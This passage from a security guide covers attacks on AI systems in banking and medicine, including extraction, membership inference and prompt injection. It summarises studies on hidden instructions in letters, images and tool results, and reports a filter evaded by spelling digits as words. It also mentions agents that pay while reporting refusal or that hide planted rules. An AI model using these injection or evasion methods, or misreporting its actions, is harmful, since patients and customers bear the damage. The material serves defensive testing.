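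There appears to be no confirmed attack of this kind on a deployed clinical device. AI Security Wire's *Incident Report*, an unsigned web page, describes an attack at an unnamed NHS trust in 2026, but no health body, regulator or news organisation seems to have confirmed it. In AuntMinnieEurope's *When your AI reads the ransom note*, the radiologist Renato Cuocolo treats tampering as a future threat. He imagines an extortionist who corrupts a small share of a hospital's data and then sells the hospital a list of the uncorrupted records.

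The lack of confirmed attacks is not very reassuring, because a successful one would look like an ordinary misreading. There is also little public information about the safety of AI medical devices. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found reports of safety risks for only 6.1% of the AI devices that the FDA had cleared by July 2023.

### Copying a model through its answers

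An attacker can copy a model by sending it many inputs and training a second model on the answers. For a simple score, the copy can be exact. Tarnbrook's 100-feature sum has 100 weights and perhaps one constant. If the bank returned exact scores and let an attacker set every feature freely, the attacker could learn the constant by setting all the features to zero, then learn each weight by raising one feature at a time to 1. This would take 101 queries. If the bank returned only "approved" or "declined", each answer would reveal far less, and the attacker would need many more queries.

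With the copy, the attacker doesn't have to build a model. They can also calculate gradients on it and search for adversarial examples without the bank seeing anything, then try the best ones on the real model. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems* (2025) describes the classic experiment, by Papernot and colleagues, in which over 84% of the inputs made this way misled an online model that returned only labels. That result is from the 2010s, and the attackers could submit any input they liked. Someone using stolen cards has to attempt a real payment for each query, and may lose the card.

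### Finding out who was in the training data

Membership inference means working out whether a particular person's record was in a model's training data. Models are often more confident about records they were trained on. Suppose a hospital trains a model only on patients of its HIV clinic, and an insurer already has one man's blood results. If the model is 99% confident about his results and about 85% confident about similar ones, the insurer can infer that he was probably in the training data and therefore attended the clinic. The attacker needs much of the person's record to begin with, so the risk comes mainly from people and organisations that already have it.

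*Prospects for AI clinical summarization* describes a test of attacks that try to identify people whose records contributed to a dataset. The test used partly synthetic health records from Vanderbilt University Medical Center and a US national research programme. The attacks' precision, the share of people identified as contributors who really were, reached as high as 80%. The test targeted released data, so it doesn't show how much a diagnostic model would reveal through its answers. Precision also depends on the proportion of contributors among the people tested. If three-quarters were contributors, guessing "yes" every time would give 75% precision.

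Differential privacy puts a limit on this kind of inference. The developer adds random noise during training so that no single record has much effect on the finished model. If *D* and *D′* are two datasets that differ by one person's record, *M* is the training procedure and *S* is any set of possible models, then

$$P(M(D) \in S) \le e^{b} \, P(M(D') \in S)$$

The privacy budget *b* (usually written *ε*, but unrelated to the step size above) sets the strength of the protection. An attacker who starts with even odds about whether someone was in the data can become at most *e*ᵇ/(1 + *e*ᵇ) certain. That is about 52% if *b* is 0.1 and 73% if it is 1, but over 99.9% if it is 8. A supplier's claim to use differential privacy therefore means little without the value of *b*.

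The noise usually makes the model less accurate, and the loss tends to be greatest for rare conditions, because the model has few examples of them to learn from.

### What the other defences cost

Adversarial training adds altered inputs, labelled with the correct answers, to the training data. It was the best defence for the neural networks in FraudBench when attacks followed the rules. FraudBench scored each model on how well it ranked bad cases above good ones, with 1 being perfect. Adversarial training raised the loan model's score under attack from 0.105 to 0.316, about the same as the undefended model scored without an attack. Scores on the two payment datasets rose much less, from 0.412 to 0.453 and from 0.501 to 0.577.

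Adversarial training can make a model less accurate on ordinary cases. According to the cancer-imaging review, it often reduces overall accuracy and rarely restores a model's original performance under attack. Even a small loss of accuracy matters in a busy payment system. If a bank handles a million payments a day and its false alarm rate rises from 0.5% to 0.6%, it stops another 1,000 legitimate payments daily.

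Input checks range from useful to harmful. FraudBench tested one that clipped any value more than three standard deviations from the average. It didn't help the loan model, and it lowered both payment models' performance under attack, from 0.412 to 0.367 and from 0.501 to 0.326. The attack moved features by at most a tenth of a standard deviation, so clipping rarely affected its changes. But clipping also reduced genuine extreme values, which often indicate fraud.

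Smoothing worked better on the ultrasound images. It recovered about 36% of the performance lost to the speckle attack and made almost no difference to clean images, but none of the defences tested gave a statistically significant improvement against the texture attack. The attacker also didn't know about the smoothing. Software can look for signs of tampering instead, and *LatAtk* cites work showing that altered medical images were easy to detect because the changes spread beyond the lesion. LatAtk is a newer attack that concentrates on the lesion, so a detector that relies on finding changes outside it may not work for long.

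Query limits slow an attacker down. With a limit of 20 images a day per account, the 500 queries in the ultrasound study would take 25 days. Someone with 25 accounts could finish in a day, so the service should also look for nearly identical images across accounts. Returning less detail helps too, but *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (2021) lists attacks that estimate gradients from decisions alone. An organisation also can't always hide detail, because a doctor may need the model's confidence score and lenders often have to give a rejected applicant reasons.

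An independent second check works only if the attack doesn't affect it in the same way. A radiologist who reads a scan before seeing the model's answer is a good check on tiny pixel changes, because the anatomy still looks the same to a person, but may not recognise a convincing fake. The Straits Times' *Fake X-rays created by AI fool radiologists* covers a study in which 17 radiologists looked at X-rays, half of them generated by AI. Only 41% noticed the fakes unprompted, and the group's average accuracy was 75% once they knew to look. The law firm Reed Smith describes an experiment in which five radiologists told real mammograms from fake ones with 29% to 71% accuracy. A hospital should therefore ask radiologists to read the scan and leave detecting fakes to software that checks where the image came from.

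A second model can also act as a check. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* treats disagreement between differently built models as a warning of poisoned training data, and the same signal might reveal an altered input. The organisation has to examine the disagreement, though, because averaging the models' answers hides it. FraudBench's combined model, which averaged three models' answers, scored 0.030 under attack on the online payments, compared with 0.412 for the single network.

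### Choosing for a scanner and for a fraud system

| Defence | Imaging model | Fraud model |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | The manufacturer has to do it; the hospital can ask for results | Worth testing, with attacks that follow the payment rules |
| Input checks | Verify each image's origin; smoothing is a cheap extra | Reject impossible records and verify what customers state; avoid clipping |
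| Limits on queries and detail | Important if outsiders can upload images | Important everywhere; show customers no scores |
| Differential privacy | Worth considering if the training data covers a sensitive group and outsiders can query the model | Seldom worth missing more fraud |
| Independent check | A radiologist reads the scan first | Payment limits and confirmation by the customer |

A hospital should first secure the path between the scanner and the model. The scanner, or the first trusted system after it, can digitally sign each image, and the model's software can reject any image that has changed since. This stops swapped and fabricated scans as well as adversarial ones, provided the attacker doesn't control the system that signs. The hospital can also ask the manufacturer for its threat analysis, because FDA guidance recommends that manufacturers consider both evasion and model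 stealing, according to *Regulatory Approaches to Cybersecurity Risk Management for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software*. Independent reading takes radiologists' time, so a hospital that can't do it for every scan could reserve it for scans where a missed finding would do the most harm.

A fraud system can't rely on signatures, because a stolen card produces a properly authenticated payment. Tarnbrook sends the score only to its payment system and adds a middle band. It still holds payments that score above 2.0, while those between 1.5 and 2.0 go through only if the customer confirms them in the bank's app. The fraudster who got a score down from 2.3 to 1.8 would now need the customer's phone as well as the card. The band also includes some legitimate purchases, so the bank counts how many customers abandon a payment at that step and adjusts the lower threshold every month.

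## Testing an AI component before release

Tarnbrook Bank has redesigned its complaints assistant so that the model that reads a letter can't choose any actions. Before the assistant handles real complaints, the bank needs to know how often an attacker could still cause serious harm, and whether the assistant still does its job. The test has six steps:

1. Write down the harm that counts as failure.
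2. State what the attacker can write, see and repeat.
3. Test the whole application, with its real tools and permissions.
4. Let the attackers change their methods as they learn.
5. Repeat each attempt, because a model can answer the same input differently each time.
6. Measure ordinary work as well, with and without attacks.

### Deciding what counts as harm

Most published tests report an attack success rate, but some successes do far more damage than others. Lee, Jang and Choi (2026), in *MPIB*, a benchmark of prompt injection in medicine, grade the harm in each answer from 0 to 4. Their attack success rate counts answers graded 2 or above. A separate clinical harm event rate counts only the severe ones:

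$$\text{CHER}_3 = \frac{\text{attacked cases with harm graded 3 or 4}}{\text{all attacked cases}}$$

Suppose 100 attacks produce 30 answers graded 2 and five graded 4. The attack success rate is 35% and the clinical harm event rate is 5%. A defence that prevented 20 of the moderate failures would reduce the attack success rate to 15% but leave the clinical harm event rate at 5%. Across the 13 open-weight models tested, defences that lowered the attack success rate did not always lower the rate of severe harm.

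Another language model graded the answers and returned unusable output for 27% of the attacked answers. The main results count those answers as unsafe, which is cautious but means the unsafe rates partly reflect grading failures. A hospital that copies the method should report unusable grades separately.

Omissions are especially hard to grade. In *What the model knows but does not say* (2026), Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues hid instructions in hospital discharge letters to make Google's Gemma 3 model leave out patients' illnesses. An automated judge that saw only the answers flagged at most two of 50 in either version of the attack. Two physicians who checked a sample also flagged almost none, because a reassuring summary looks normal to someone who doesn't know what is missing.

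In another version, the hidden text made the model recommend a particular blood-pressure drug in all 50 answers, and the judge flagged none of them. The manipulation was obvious only in comparison with answers produced without an attack, where the model never recommended that drug. A tester therefore needs a correct answer for each case, written before anyone sees the model's output.

### What the attacker controls

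Hashemi Natanzi and Tang classify attackers by their access. Some can only type questions, some control a document that the application will read, and some can edit stored data or work inside the organisation. A real attacker may move from one position to another. The test plan should list the positions it covers, because results for one don't apply to the others.

For example, *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) gave medical agents a plain instruction to prescribe a drug the patient was allergic to. The instruction succeeded in 66.7% of cases with Claude Opus 4.6 and 46.7% with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. This result matters to a hospital if someone could steal a doctor's login, but it is weak evidence of what someone could achieve by putting instructions in a referral letter.

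In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, published in *JAMA Network Open* in December 2025, Lee, Jun and colleagues simulated 12 conversations between a patient and a chatbot. They used three inexpensive models: GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. Partway through each conversation, software added hidden instructions to the patient's message, some of them backed by invented research.

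Each model went through each scenario three times with the attack and three times without, giving 108 attacked and 108 unattacked conversations. The models made the unsafe recommendation in 102 of the attacked conversations (94.4%) and four of the unattacked ones. In 75 of the 108 attacked conversations, the unsafe recommendation persisted two turns later. The breakdown by severity is less reliable than the total because it counts 36 conversations as extremely high harm, while the study's list of scenarios implies 45.

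A smaller experiment in October 2025 tested whether an attack could make three leading models recommend thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient. The attack worked in all five runs with GPT-5, all five with Gemini 2.5 Pro and four of five with Claude Sonnet 4.5. None of the models recommended the drug without the attack. This is convincing evidence that the attack works, but five successes in five runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 55%.

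The attacker in this experiment altered the patient's message before it reached the model, as a malicious browser extension might. Someone with that much control could also rewrite the answer on the patient's screen, so they wouldn't need to manipulate the model. The hidden text arrived as part of the user's message, and developers train models to follow instructions there more readily than instructions in a document. No clinician reviewed the advice. The study is good evidence that these models would give dangerous advice when instructed to, but it doesn't show how often instructions planted in a document would succeed in a hospital's own application.

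The developers of all six models have since released newer ones, and nobody seems to have published a direct repeat of the study. The 94.4% figure is a reason for a hospital to test its own assistant, but it isn't a reliable estimate of what that test will find.

### Testing the whole application

A scan of the code and settings is a sensible start because it is quick. The scanner that Zhang and colleagues built checks 22,000 lines in under a second, so it can run at every release and block any release that has a serious flaw. But it doesn't carry out any attacks, and it follows data only within a single function. Testers need a running copy of the application to find out what an injection can do.

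In *Why Trust Your Agent?*, Kearns (2026) ran this kind of test on a medical application that writes reports on hospital visits. In the original design, a single agent had every tool, and the application built its prompts from data that a user's browser could change. It also reused one conversation for different users, so an injection in one person's request could retrieve another patient's report, a flaw that testing the model alone would have missed.

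The redesign divided the work among several agents, each with a short list of permitted tools, and built the prompts on the server. It also added an injection filter and checks on the agents' tool use. Kearns tested both designs on invented patient records with five small commercial models, running each attack once per model and design. Of the 500 attacks, 100 altered data in the user's browser, a route that the redesign removed. The table shows the other 400.

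| Attacker's goal | Attacks on each design | Success, original | Success, redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the diagnosis through a text field | 30 | 76.7% | 73.3% |
| Change the diagnosis through a retrieved record | 50 | 48.0% | 20.0% |
| Disclose data or hidden instructions | 70 | 12.9% | 4.3% |
| Misuse a tool | 25 | 28.0% | 0% |
| Replace the report's content | 25 | 40.0% | 0% |

The redesign worked well against attacks that needed access the agents no longer had. It barely helped against a false diagnosis planted in a text field, because the agent's job was to write a diagnosis in the report. Kearns suggests having ordinary code insert the diagnostic tools' results after the model has finished writing, so planted text can't change them, but did not test this.

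The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any one control, because all of them changed together. Of the 43 attacks that worked only on the original design, the list of permitted tools stopped six and the filter stopped at most six, according to the logs. The other 31 may have failed because of any of the remaining changes, or by chance. The original was also unusually weak, so part of the gain came from repairing ordinary mistakes. To measure one control's effect, a tester could switch off that control in the finished design and rerun the same attacks.

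Report accuracy rose from 72.5% to 86.5%, which suggests that securing an application doesn't have to make it less useful. But Kearns wrote the attacks and the filter and scored the results himself, and he grouped the attacks by goal only after seeing the outcomes. An organisation should have someone outside the project team write and score at least some of the test attacks.

### Letting attackers adapt

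The filter in Kearns's study rejected two of the 20 attacks that arrived through text fields. Both used well-known phrases for overriding instructions. Two others, written as physicians' notes, passed the filter and worked on every model under both designs. A tester who had tried only the well-known phrases would have greatly overestimated how well the filter worked.

Other tests found similar differences between styles of attack. In *LongPIBench* (2026), the simplest injection changed GPT-4.1's assessment of a résumé 18% of the time, while one that falsely claimed authority did so 98% of the time. Attacks can also work without containing an instruction. *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools* asked models to choose between genuine and falsified medical guidelines. In 61.7% of cases they chose a version with drug warnings removed, compared with 43.8% for versions containing injected instructions.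 The test set therefore also needs false statements and omissions.

Programs can do some of the work of adapting attacks. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), a program that used GPT-5 to write and revise its attacks succeeded against GPT-5 at least once in four attempts about 30% of the time. It did much better than attacks developed on open-weight models and then reused against GPT-5.

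Skilled people can find still more, as they did in the competition with over 500 participants described earlier. A bank can't recruit that many, but it can give two or three good testers the design documents and enough time to follow up on partial successes. A weakness they can find only with the documents still matters, because an attacker could learn the same details from a former employee or a leaked document.

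Testers should also check what remains after an attack appears to fail. In *Bad Memory* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 recognised a planted rule to favour a brand and refused to follow it, but left the user to delete it, so the rule was still there in later sessions. GPT-5.2 never followed a planted instruction to use a tool without authorisation, but moved it to a different file without identifying it as malicious. A test that ended with the first session would have counted both attacks as fully blocked.

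### What no successful attacks can prove

Suppose testers make *n* independent attempts and none succeeds. If the true success rate were *p*, the chance of that result would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that would make it only 5% likely:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

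| Attempts without a success | The true rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 25 | 11% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

In Kearns's study, none of the 25 attempts to misuse a tool succeeded against the redesign. Using a slightly different method, he puts the upper bound on the success rate at 13.3%. A test with no successful attacks can therefore still be consistent with a failure rate that a hospital would find unacceptable. A single success in 300 attempts raises the upper bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

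The rule assumes that the attempts are independent and are a random sample of what attackers will do. A fixed list of old attacks meets neither condition. Suppose the 300 attempts are 30 attacks with ten runs each. If each attack either always works or always fails, the repeats add no information, and the bound is 3/30, or 10%.

Even the 10% figure would apply only to attacks like those on the list. The 30 attacks have already been published, so the model's developer may have trained on them and the filter may recognise them. An attacker can use a new attack instead, and running the list 10,000 times would not show whether it would succeed.

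An old list of attacks is still worth running after every update, to check that none the bank has already dealt with works again. Each attack also needs more than one run, because a single run can make the application look safer or less safe than it is. Kearns found five cases where an attack worked only on the redesigned application, but he couldn't tell whether the redesign had caused them because he had run each test only once.

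When a harm must never happen, a bank needs better evidence than a count of failed injections. It can test the record system directly by using the assistant's credential to request other customers' records. If the system refuses because of the credential, it will refuse the same request from the assistant however an injected letter is worded.

### Measuring usefulness as well

An assistant that refused to read any letters would pass a test that only checked whether it followed injected instructions, so *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for agents, also measures how well each model completes the user's task with and without an attack. Claude Haiku 4.5 carried out the attacker's goal in only 8.4% of runs, but its task score fell from 75.0% to 52.6% under attack, which might be enough for an attacker who only wanted to disrupt a hospital.

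INFUSE also found a success rate of 26.3% for GPT-5 and 8.4% for the smaller GPT-5 Nano, so a buyer can't assume that the more capable model is safer.

Runs without an attack also show how often the model would produce the attacker's preferred result anyway. In LongPIBench, GPT-4o gave that result for 5% of résumés that contained no attack, so part of the 12% success rate for the simplest injection was ordinary error. *The Model Knows Better* (2026), a study of medical systems, therefore counts an attack as successful only if it changes a correct answer to the one the attacker wanted. It reports this success rate alongside accuracy without an attack, because a model that is usually wrong gives few correct answers that an attack could change.

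In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (*Nature Communications*, 2025), Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues asked four general-purpose models to describe images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers, including CT scans, endoscopy pictures and photographs of skin. In 594 attacks, they added text telling the model to report a healthy organ. The text was either in the prompt or in an image, where it could be too faint or small for a person to notice. This attack relies on the model reading the words, unlike pixel-level attacks on predictive models.

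| Model | Cancers missed without an attack | Cancers missed with an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

The attacks worked, but the results in the first column are enough to rule these models out for diagnosis. Even the best model missed about one in six cancers, although the cancers were visually obvious. Telling the models to behave ethically, or having a second copy check the first one's answer, failed to protect three of the four models. For the fourth, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the ethical instructions cut successful attacks from 64.8% to 27.8%.

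The route is plausible because hospitals often receive images from outside radiologists on discs or through shared servers. The task was less realistic because each model received a single picture and a request to describe it, while a radiologist would examine a full scan with the patient's history.

All four models are now obsolete. *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a retest. It shares two authors with the cancer-image study but tests models on surgical video. False text that stayed on screen throughout a clip reduced Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy from 74% to 22%, and the newer Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80% to 50%. This suggests some improvement between Gemini versions, though not enough for use in an operating theatre. The tasks were different and these models are also out of date, so we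 don't know how today's models would do on the cancer images.

### Payment agents

A bank testing a payment agent has less published evidence to use. The survey of agents in commerce by Mao and colleagues proposes an agenda for a benchmark but gives no attack rates, and it describes some of its 12 attack routes as speculative. It grades agents by autonomy, from those that only advise to those that manage money with no one checking individual payments. The bank can accept fewer failures from a more autonomous agent.

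The closest results come from *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), which tested attacks on compliance documents written by language models. The average success rate was 55.8% for GPT-4o and 10.7% for the much newer Claude Sonnet 5. A bank that relied on results for older models could therefore badly misjudge a current one.

The averages also don't show how often attempts to falsify information succeed. This type of attack matters most to a bank because a fraudster would put false information in an invoice. It worked every time on GPT-4o. On Claude Sonnet 5, four other types of attack succeeded between 0% and 5% of the time. For that model's average to reach 10.7%, at least one type must have succeeded considerably more often, and falsification seems the most likely.

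Until there is better public evidence, the bank has to build its own test. It can connect the agent to a copy of the payment system with invented accounts, then send it realistic invoices. Some would contain hidden instructions, and others would only give the wrong bank details or claim that the supplier had changed banks. The testers should check the ledger to score each attempt, because an agent can send a payment and then report that it refused. They should also split a large theft across many sessions to check that the daily limit applies to the combined total.

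### The complaints assistant's test record

Tarnbrook gives two testers from outside the project and one attack program ten working days to try 40 scenarios, with 30 attempts at each. Twelve handlers then work through the attacked complaints, mixed with ordinary ones, without knowing which are which.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | Dated versions of both models, the prompts, the filter and the policy index, all matching the bill of materials |
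| Setup | A full copy of the application with 500 invented customers; payments go to a test ledger |
| Attacker | Anyone who can send a complaint or supply a document that a customer attaches; knows the design; sees only acknowledgements and replies |
| Ordinary complaints | 291 of 300 forms correct; the filter wrongly flagged six |
| The same complaints with attacks added | 274 of 300 forms correct |
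| Known attacks | 150 attacks, four runs each; none caused serious harm |
| Another customer's data disclosed | None of 40 scenarios; the record system refused all 500 direct requests |
| Payment without approval or to an account not on file | None of 40 scenarios; the payment tool refused all 200 direct requests |
| Payment proposed that nobody owed | Seven of 40 scenarios; the same lie in visible text worked in six |
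| Important fact missing from the summary | 11 of 40 scenarios; handlers noticed nine |
| Attacker's contact details in a reply | Three of 40 scenarios |
| Not tested | A stolen handler's login; an attack by a supplier's employee |

Even if the 40 scenarios were a fair sample, with no successes the upper bound on the disclosure rate is still about 7.5%. The bank's confidence that the assistant won't disclose another customer's data comes mainly from the 500 refused requests.

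The head of complaints agreed the grounds for refusing release before the test began, so that an approaching deadline couldn't change them. Tarnbrook will not release the assistant if:

- an attack discloses another customer's data, sends money without approval or to an account not on file, or puts an attacker's contact details in a reply, even once;
- any limit in ordinary code fails when a tester tries it directly;
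- hidden instructions produce undeserved payments in more than two scenarios beyond those where a visible lie works;
- handlers miss more than a quarter of the summaries that leave out something important;
- fewer than 285 of the 300 ordinary forms are correct;
- the testers find a new route to serious harm in the last three days, which would suggest that there are more to find;
- any result is missing, or the version for release differs from the one tested.

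The three replies containing an attacker's contact details are enough to stop the release. The writing model never sees the letter, so the design should have prevented them. But the handlers found its drafts stiff and had been pasting in sentences from the summary, which the reading model had written after seeing the attacker's text. One of those sentences gave a fraudster's phone number as the bank's helpline. The testers would not have found this without real handlers taking part in the test.

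Tarnbrook's engineers add a check that blocks any reply containing a phone number or web address that isn't on the bank's own list. The testers get a number past it within a day by writing the digits as words. The bank then also turns off copying from the summary, and the testers' three days start again.

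## Monitoring, stopping and reporting failures

If Tarnbrook Bank's complaints assistant passes the repeated test and goes into service, the bank still has to monitor it. Naresh Raheja, a former official at a US bank regulator, told Reuters that deployed agents can behave in ways that testing did not reveal, according to Hindustan Times. In the Bank of England's survey, as Legal 500 summarises it, controls on data risk before deployment were more common than monitoring afterwards.

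### Why an attack can look like normal use

If a hidden instruction in a letter makes an assistant open a customer's transactions, no login fails and no program crashes, because the assistant's credentials are valid and the query is permitted. The record system never receives the text that prompted the query, so it logs the query as it would if a handler had asked about the customer's account.

The Reuters article *Analysis-High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation*, published in the Miami Herald, describes how attackers persuaded Meta's support chatbot to reset the credentials of Instagram accounts. They took over several accounts, including the dormant Obama White House page and that of the retailer Sephora. The chatbot could reset credentials for genuine users, so a monitor that looked only for forbidden actions would probably have missed the attack.

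An agent can also surprise its users without any attacker. Muse, the personal agent that Meta launched in September 2026, reminded a Meta employee to answer a message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service she had not connected to Muse. The Straits Times' *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent*, which carries a Reuters investigation, reports that testers reproduced the access. On an Android phone, Muse read the messages from notifications using a permission granted during setup, and the phone's permission system worked as designed.

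The same investigation describes a more worrying message of unknown cause. A Meta employee who used Muse to check the weather for fishing received two bank balances, exact to the cent, although he had never discussed banking with it. He feared they were someone else's. Meta said that many apparent mix-ups between accounts were hallucinations, which it had already addressed. Reuters could not establish whether the balances were real, so the case is not evidence that Muse leaked anyone's bank data.

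If a bank's assistant showed a customer what looked like someone else's balance, the bank would need to find out quickly whether the balance was real, because disclosing a real one may be a reportable data breach, while an invented one is only an error. Staff could search everything the model received before it answered. If the balance is there, they can trace it to the record it came from. If it isn't, the model probably made it up, unless the application sent the customer an answer meant for someone else. To rule that out, the bank needs the same request number on the model's output and on the message the customer saw.

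### Tracing an action to the text behind it

An investigator usually starts with a bad action and works backwards, so each log entry needs a link to the one before it.

| What to record | What an investigator can learn |
|---|---|
| Case, session and request numbers, and who started the session | Which events belong together |
| Versions of the models, prompts, filter and settings | How to rebuild the same conditions |
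| Every passage in the context, with its source, order and fingerprint | Which outsiders' text the model received |
| The model's full output, including each tool call | What the model asked for |
| The credential used, the tool's response and any refusal | What the system allowed |
| The numbers of the records returned | Whose data the model received |
| Each approval, and what the screen showed at the time | Whether the person could have noticed |
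| The destination of each message, and anything saved to memory | Who received data, and what may still be contaminated |

Suppose Tarnbrook finds it paid a customer £85 it did not owe. The payment entry leads to a handler's approval, the approval to the form, and the form to one request to the reading model. That request's context contained a letter and a four-page attachment with a line of white text on page three.

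This shows that the model received the hidden line, but not that the line caused the payment. The bank can test whether it did by repeating the request ten times with page three and ten times without it. If nine of the first ten runs produce the false entry and none of the others do, the page is very probably the cause. The test works only if the bank can still call the same version of the model.

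The logs now contain the attacker's text, so if the bank uses a language model to summarise its security alerts, that model needs the same isolation as the one that reads complaints.

### Keeping customers' data out of the logs

A log of every context given to the model is a second copy of the customers' records, and more engineers may be able to open it than the original. A hospital's log would contain diagnoses and test results. Removing personal details automatically helps, but the software will miss some and may also strip out the invisible characters that carried an attack.

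Tarnbrook keeps two stores. The event log holds numbers, times, versions, decisions and fingerprints, but no free text, and the bank keeps it for two years. The exact text goes into a separate encrypted store, which deletes it after 180 days unless an investigator puts a case on hold. Opening an entry in that store requires two people and is itself logged.

Anyone can recover a phone number from a standard fingerprint by running every possible number through the same function and seeing which result matches, so the bank uses a version that depends on a secret key. The GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, would still treat many of these entries as personal data because the bank can link them back to customers.

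A shorter retention period would expose less data, but it could also destroy evidence. The attackers in the Salesloft case had access to the company's code months before they began copying customers' records. With 30-day retention, evidence of that early access would have been deleted before anyone looked for it.

### How much to monitor

In a position paper, Zhang and colleagues make a general case for monitoring, arguing that no sizeable system is free of defects and that better models won't make one immune. Attacks on a language model cause failures that depend on context and are harder to recognise than faults in ordinary software, which usually have clear symptoms. They therefore argue that organisations should treat such attacks as an expected part of running the application. They base their approach on endpoint detection and response, in which a security team continuously watches an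 organisation's computers for intrusions.

The proposal divides an application into eight stages, from the user's request to the final answer, and covers 14 categories of threat. For prompt injection, it recommends checking whether a tool has returned a sentence in a field that should hold only true or false. It also recommends recording where outside text sits in the context, since models are more likely to follow text near the end. To detect disguised text, the application can compare the raw input with a cleaned version and count the invisible characters.

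The first part of the argument is convincing, and the test results in earlier sections support it. The paper also says the primary need for trustworthy deployment is better system-level monitoring, not better models. That is harder to accept for a bank or hospital, because a credential with narrow permissions can prevent a loss, while monitoring mostly limits how long it continues.

False alarms also add up across so many checks. Suppose a bank's chatbot has 50,000 sessions a day and the bank runs 20 independent checks on each, every one of which wrongly flags one honest session in 1,000. The share of honest sessions with at least one alarm is

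$$1 - 0.999^{20} \approx 2\%$$

That is about 1,000 alarms a day. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take about 165 hours, or the full working day of more than 20 people. Staff would soon start closing alarms without reading them.

Storage costs much less than the people who investigate alarms and, if the checks use language models, the extra model calls. If each session makes five calls to a model and each context takes up 100 kilobytes, the bank stores 25 gigabytes a day, or about 9 terabytes a year. Saving each passage once and referring to it by its fingerprint would reduce that.

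The paper's list therefore works better as a guide to what to record than to what should wake someone at night. Tarnbrook reserves urgent alarms for events that honest use almost never causes:

- the record system refuses a request for another customer's record;
- the payment tool refuses an account that isn't on the customer's file;
- the reply check blocks a phone number or web address that isn't on the bank's list;
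- the number of proposed payments in an hour is far above normal for that time of day;
- a program opens a decoy record, which belongs to an invented customer whom no real case concerns.

Everything else goes into the log, and an analyst examines a random sample each week. The log should also include the decisions of any separate checking program. In Muse, for example, a component called Sentinel decides whether to allow a proposed action, block it or ask the user, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). A sudden rise in blocked actions would be worth investigating even if every block worked.

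### What to do when an alarm is real

The order matters because an agent can do more damage while people investigate, and a careless shutdown can erase the evidence.

1. Stop the tools. The service that passes on the agent's tool calls should refuse all of them, including queued payments, scheduled emails and calls from other agents it has started. The switch has to be outside the agent, and staff should avoid restarting the application, which may clear the context.
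2. Revoke the credentials. Stopping the tools does nothing about a token that an attacker has already copied and can use from elsewhere. The bank cancels the agent's own tokens and any other credential that the agent could read.
3. Preserve the context. Staff copy the text, the agent's memory, the logs and the version numbers to a place the application can't alter. They also ask the model's host to keep its records, which it might otherwise delete within days.
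4. Find other poisoned records. The attacker may have sent the same text in several complaints. Staff search for its fingerprint, similar wording, the same sender and anything the assistant saved after reading it, using ordinary search tools instead of the assistant.
5. Switch to a manual or simpler process. Someone should start preparing this as soon as the tools stop, since customers are already waiting.
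6. Retest. The bank repairs the weakness and replays the original attack with many variations. It also reruns the ordinary complaints, then restores the tools one at a time, starting with those that can only read.

Hindustan Times reports that the "kill switches" US banks are reviewing would also identify any processes the agent had created. Those processes may keep running after the agent stops.

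### When switching off does harm

One source in the same report says banks are testing backup processes for loans, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews, because shutting down an agent can disrupt this work. How long a bank can manage without an AI component depends on what the component does.

Tarnbrook can answer complaints more slowly without the assistant, because British rules give a bank up to eight weeks to send its final response to most complaints. A backlog would build up, though. If each of the 400 daily complaints took a handler 25 minutes longer, the extra work would come to 167 hours a day, or the time of about 24 of the 60 handlers.

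Turning a model off is harder in lending. Suppose a lender receives 600 applications a day, a model decides 500 of them, and its underwriters can handle 300 a day. If the lender turns the model off, the backlog grows by 300 applications a day. After a week, some applicants will have lost the house or car they wanted to buy.

A card payment needs an answer within seconds. If the fraud model stops and the payment system lets everything through, thieves can spend freely, but if it holds everything, customers can't buy food. The bank needs simpler backup rules ready, such as limits on the amount of a payment and the number of payments per hour. These rules have to hold no more payments than staff can review, so a team that can review 4,000 a day couldn't keep up with rules that hold 12,000.

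An attacker who knows that a bank disconnects its fraud model after a suspicious input could trigger the shutdown deliberately, then use stolen cards while the model is off. The bank's fallback rules therefore have to withstand deliberate fraud for a day or two. It also helps if staff can block one tool, one sender or one type of document and leave the rest running.

### Who has to be told, and when

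The reporting laws have different triggers, so one incident can start several clocks.

| Law | Who reports, and what triggers the duty | Deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| DORA, the EU's financial resilience law | A financial firm, when it classifies an incident as major | First notice within 4 hours of classification and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware; intermediate report within 72 hours of the first notice; final report within a month of the intermediate report |
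| GDPR | The organisation responsible for personal data, after a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk | Regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware; the people affected without undue delay if the risk to them is high |
| Cyber Resilience Act (EU) | The maker of a hardware or software product, on learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in it or that a severe incident has affected its security | Early warning within 24 hours; fuller notice within 72 hours; final report 14 days after a fix is available for a vulnerability, or a month after the fuller notice for an incident |
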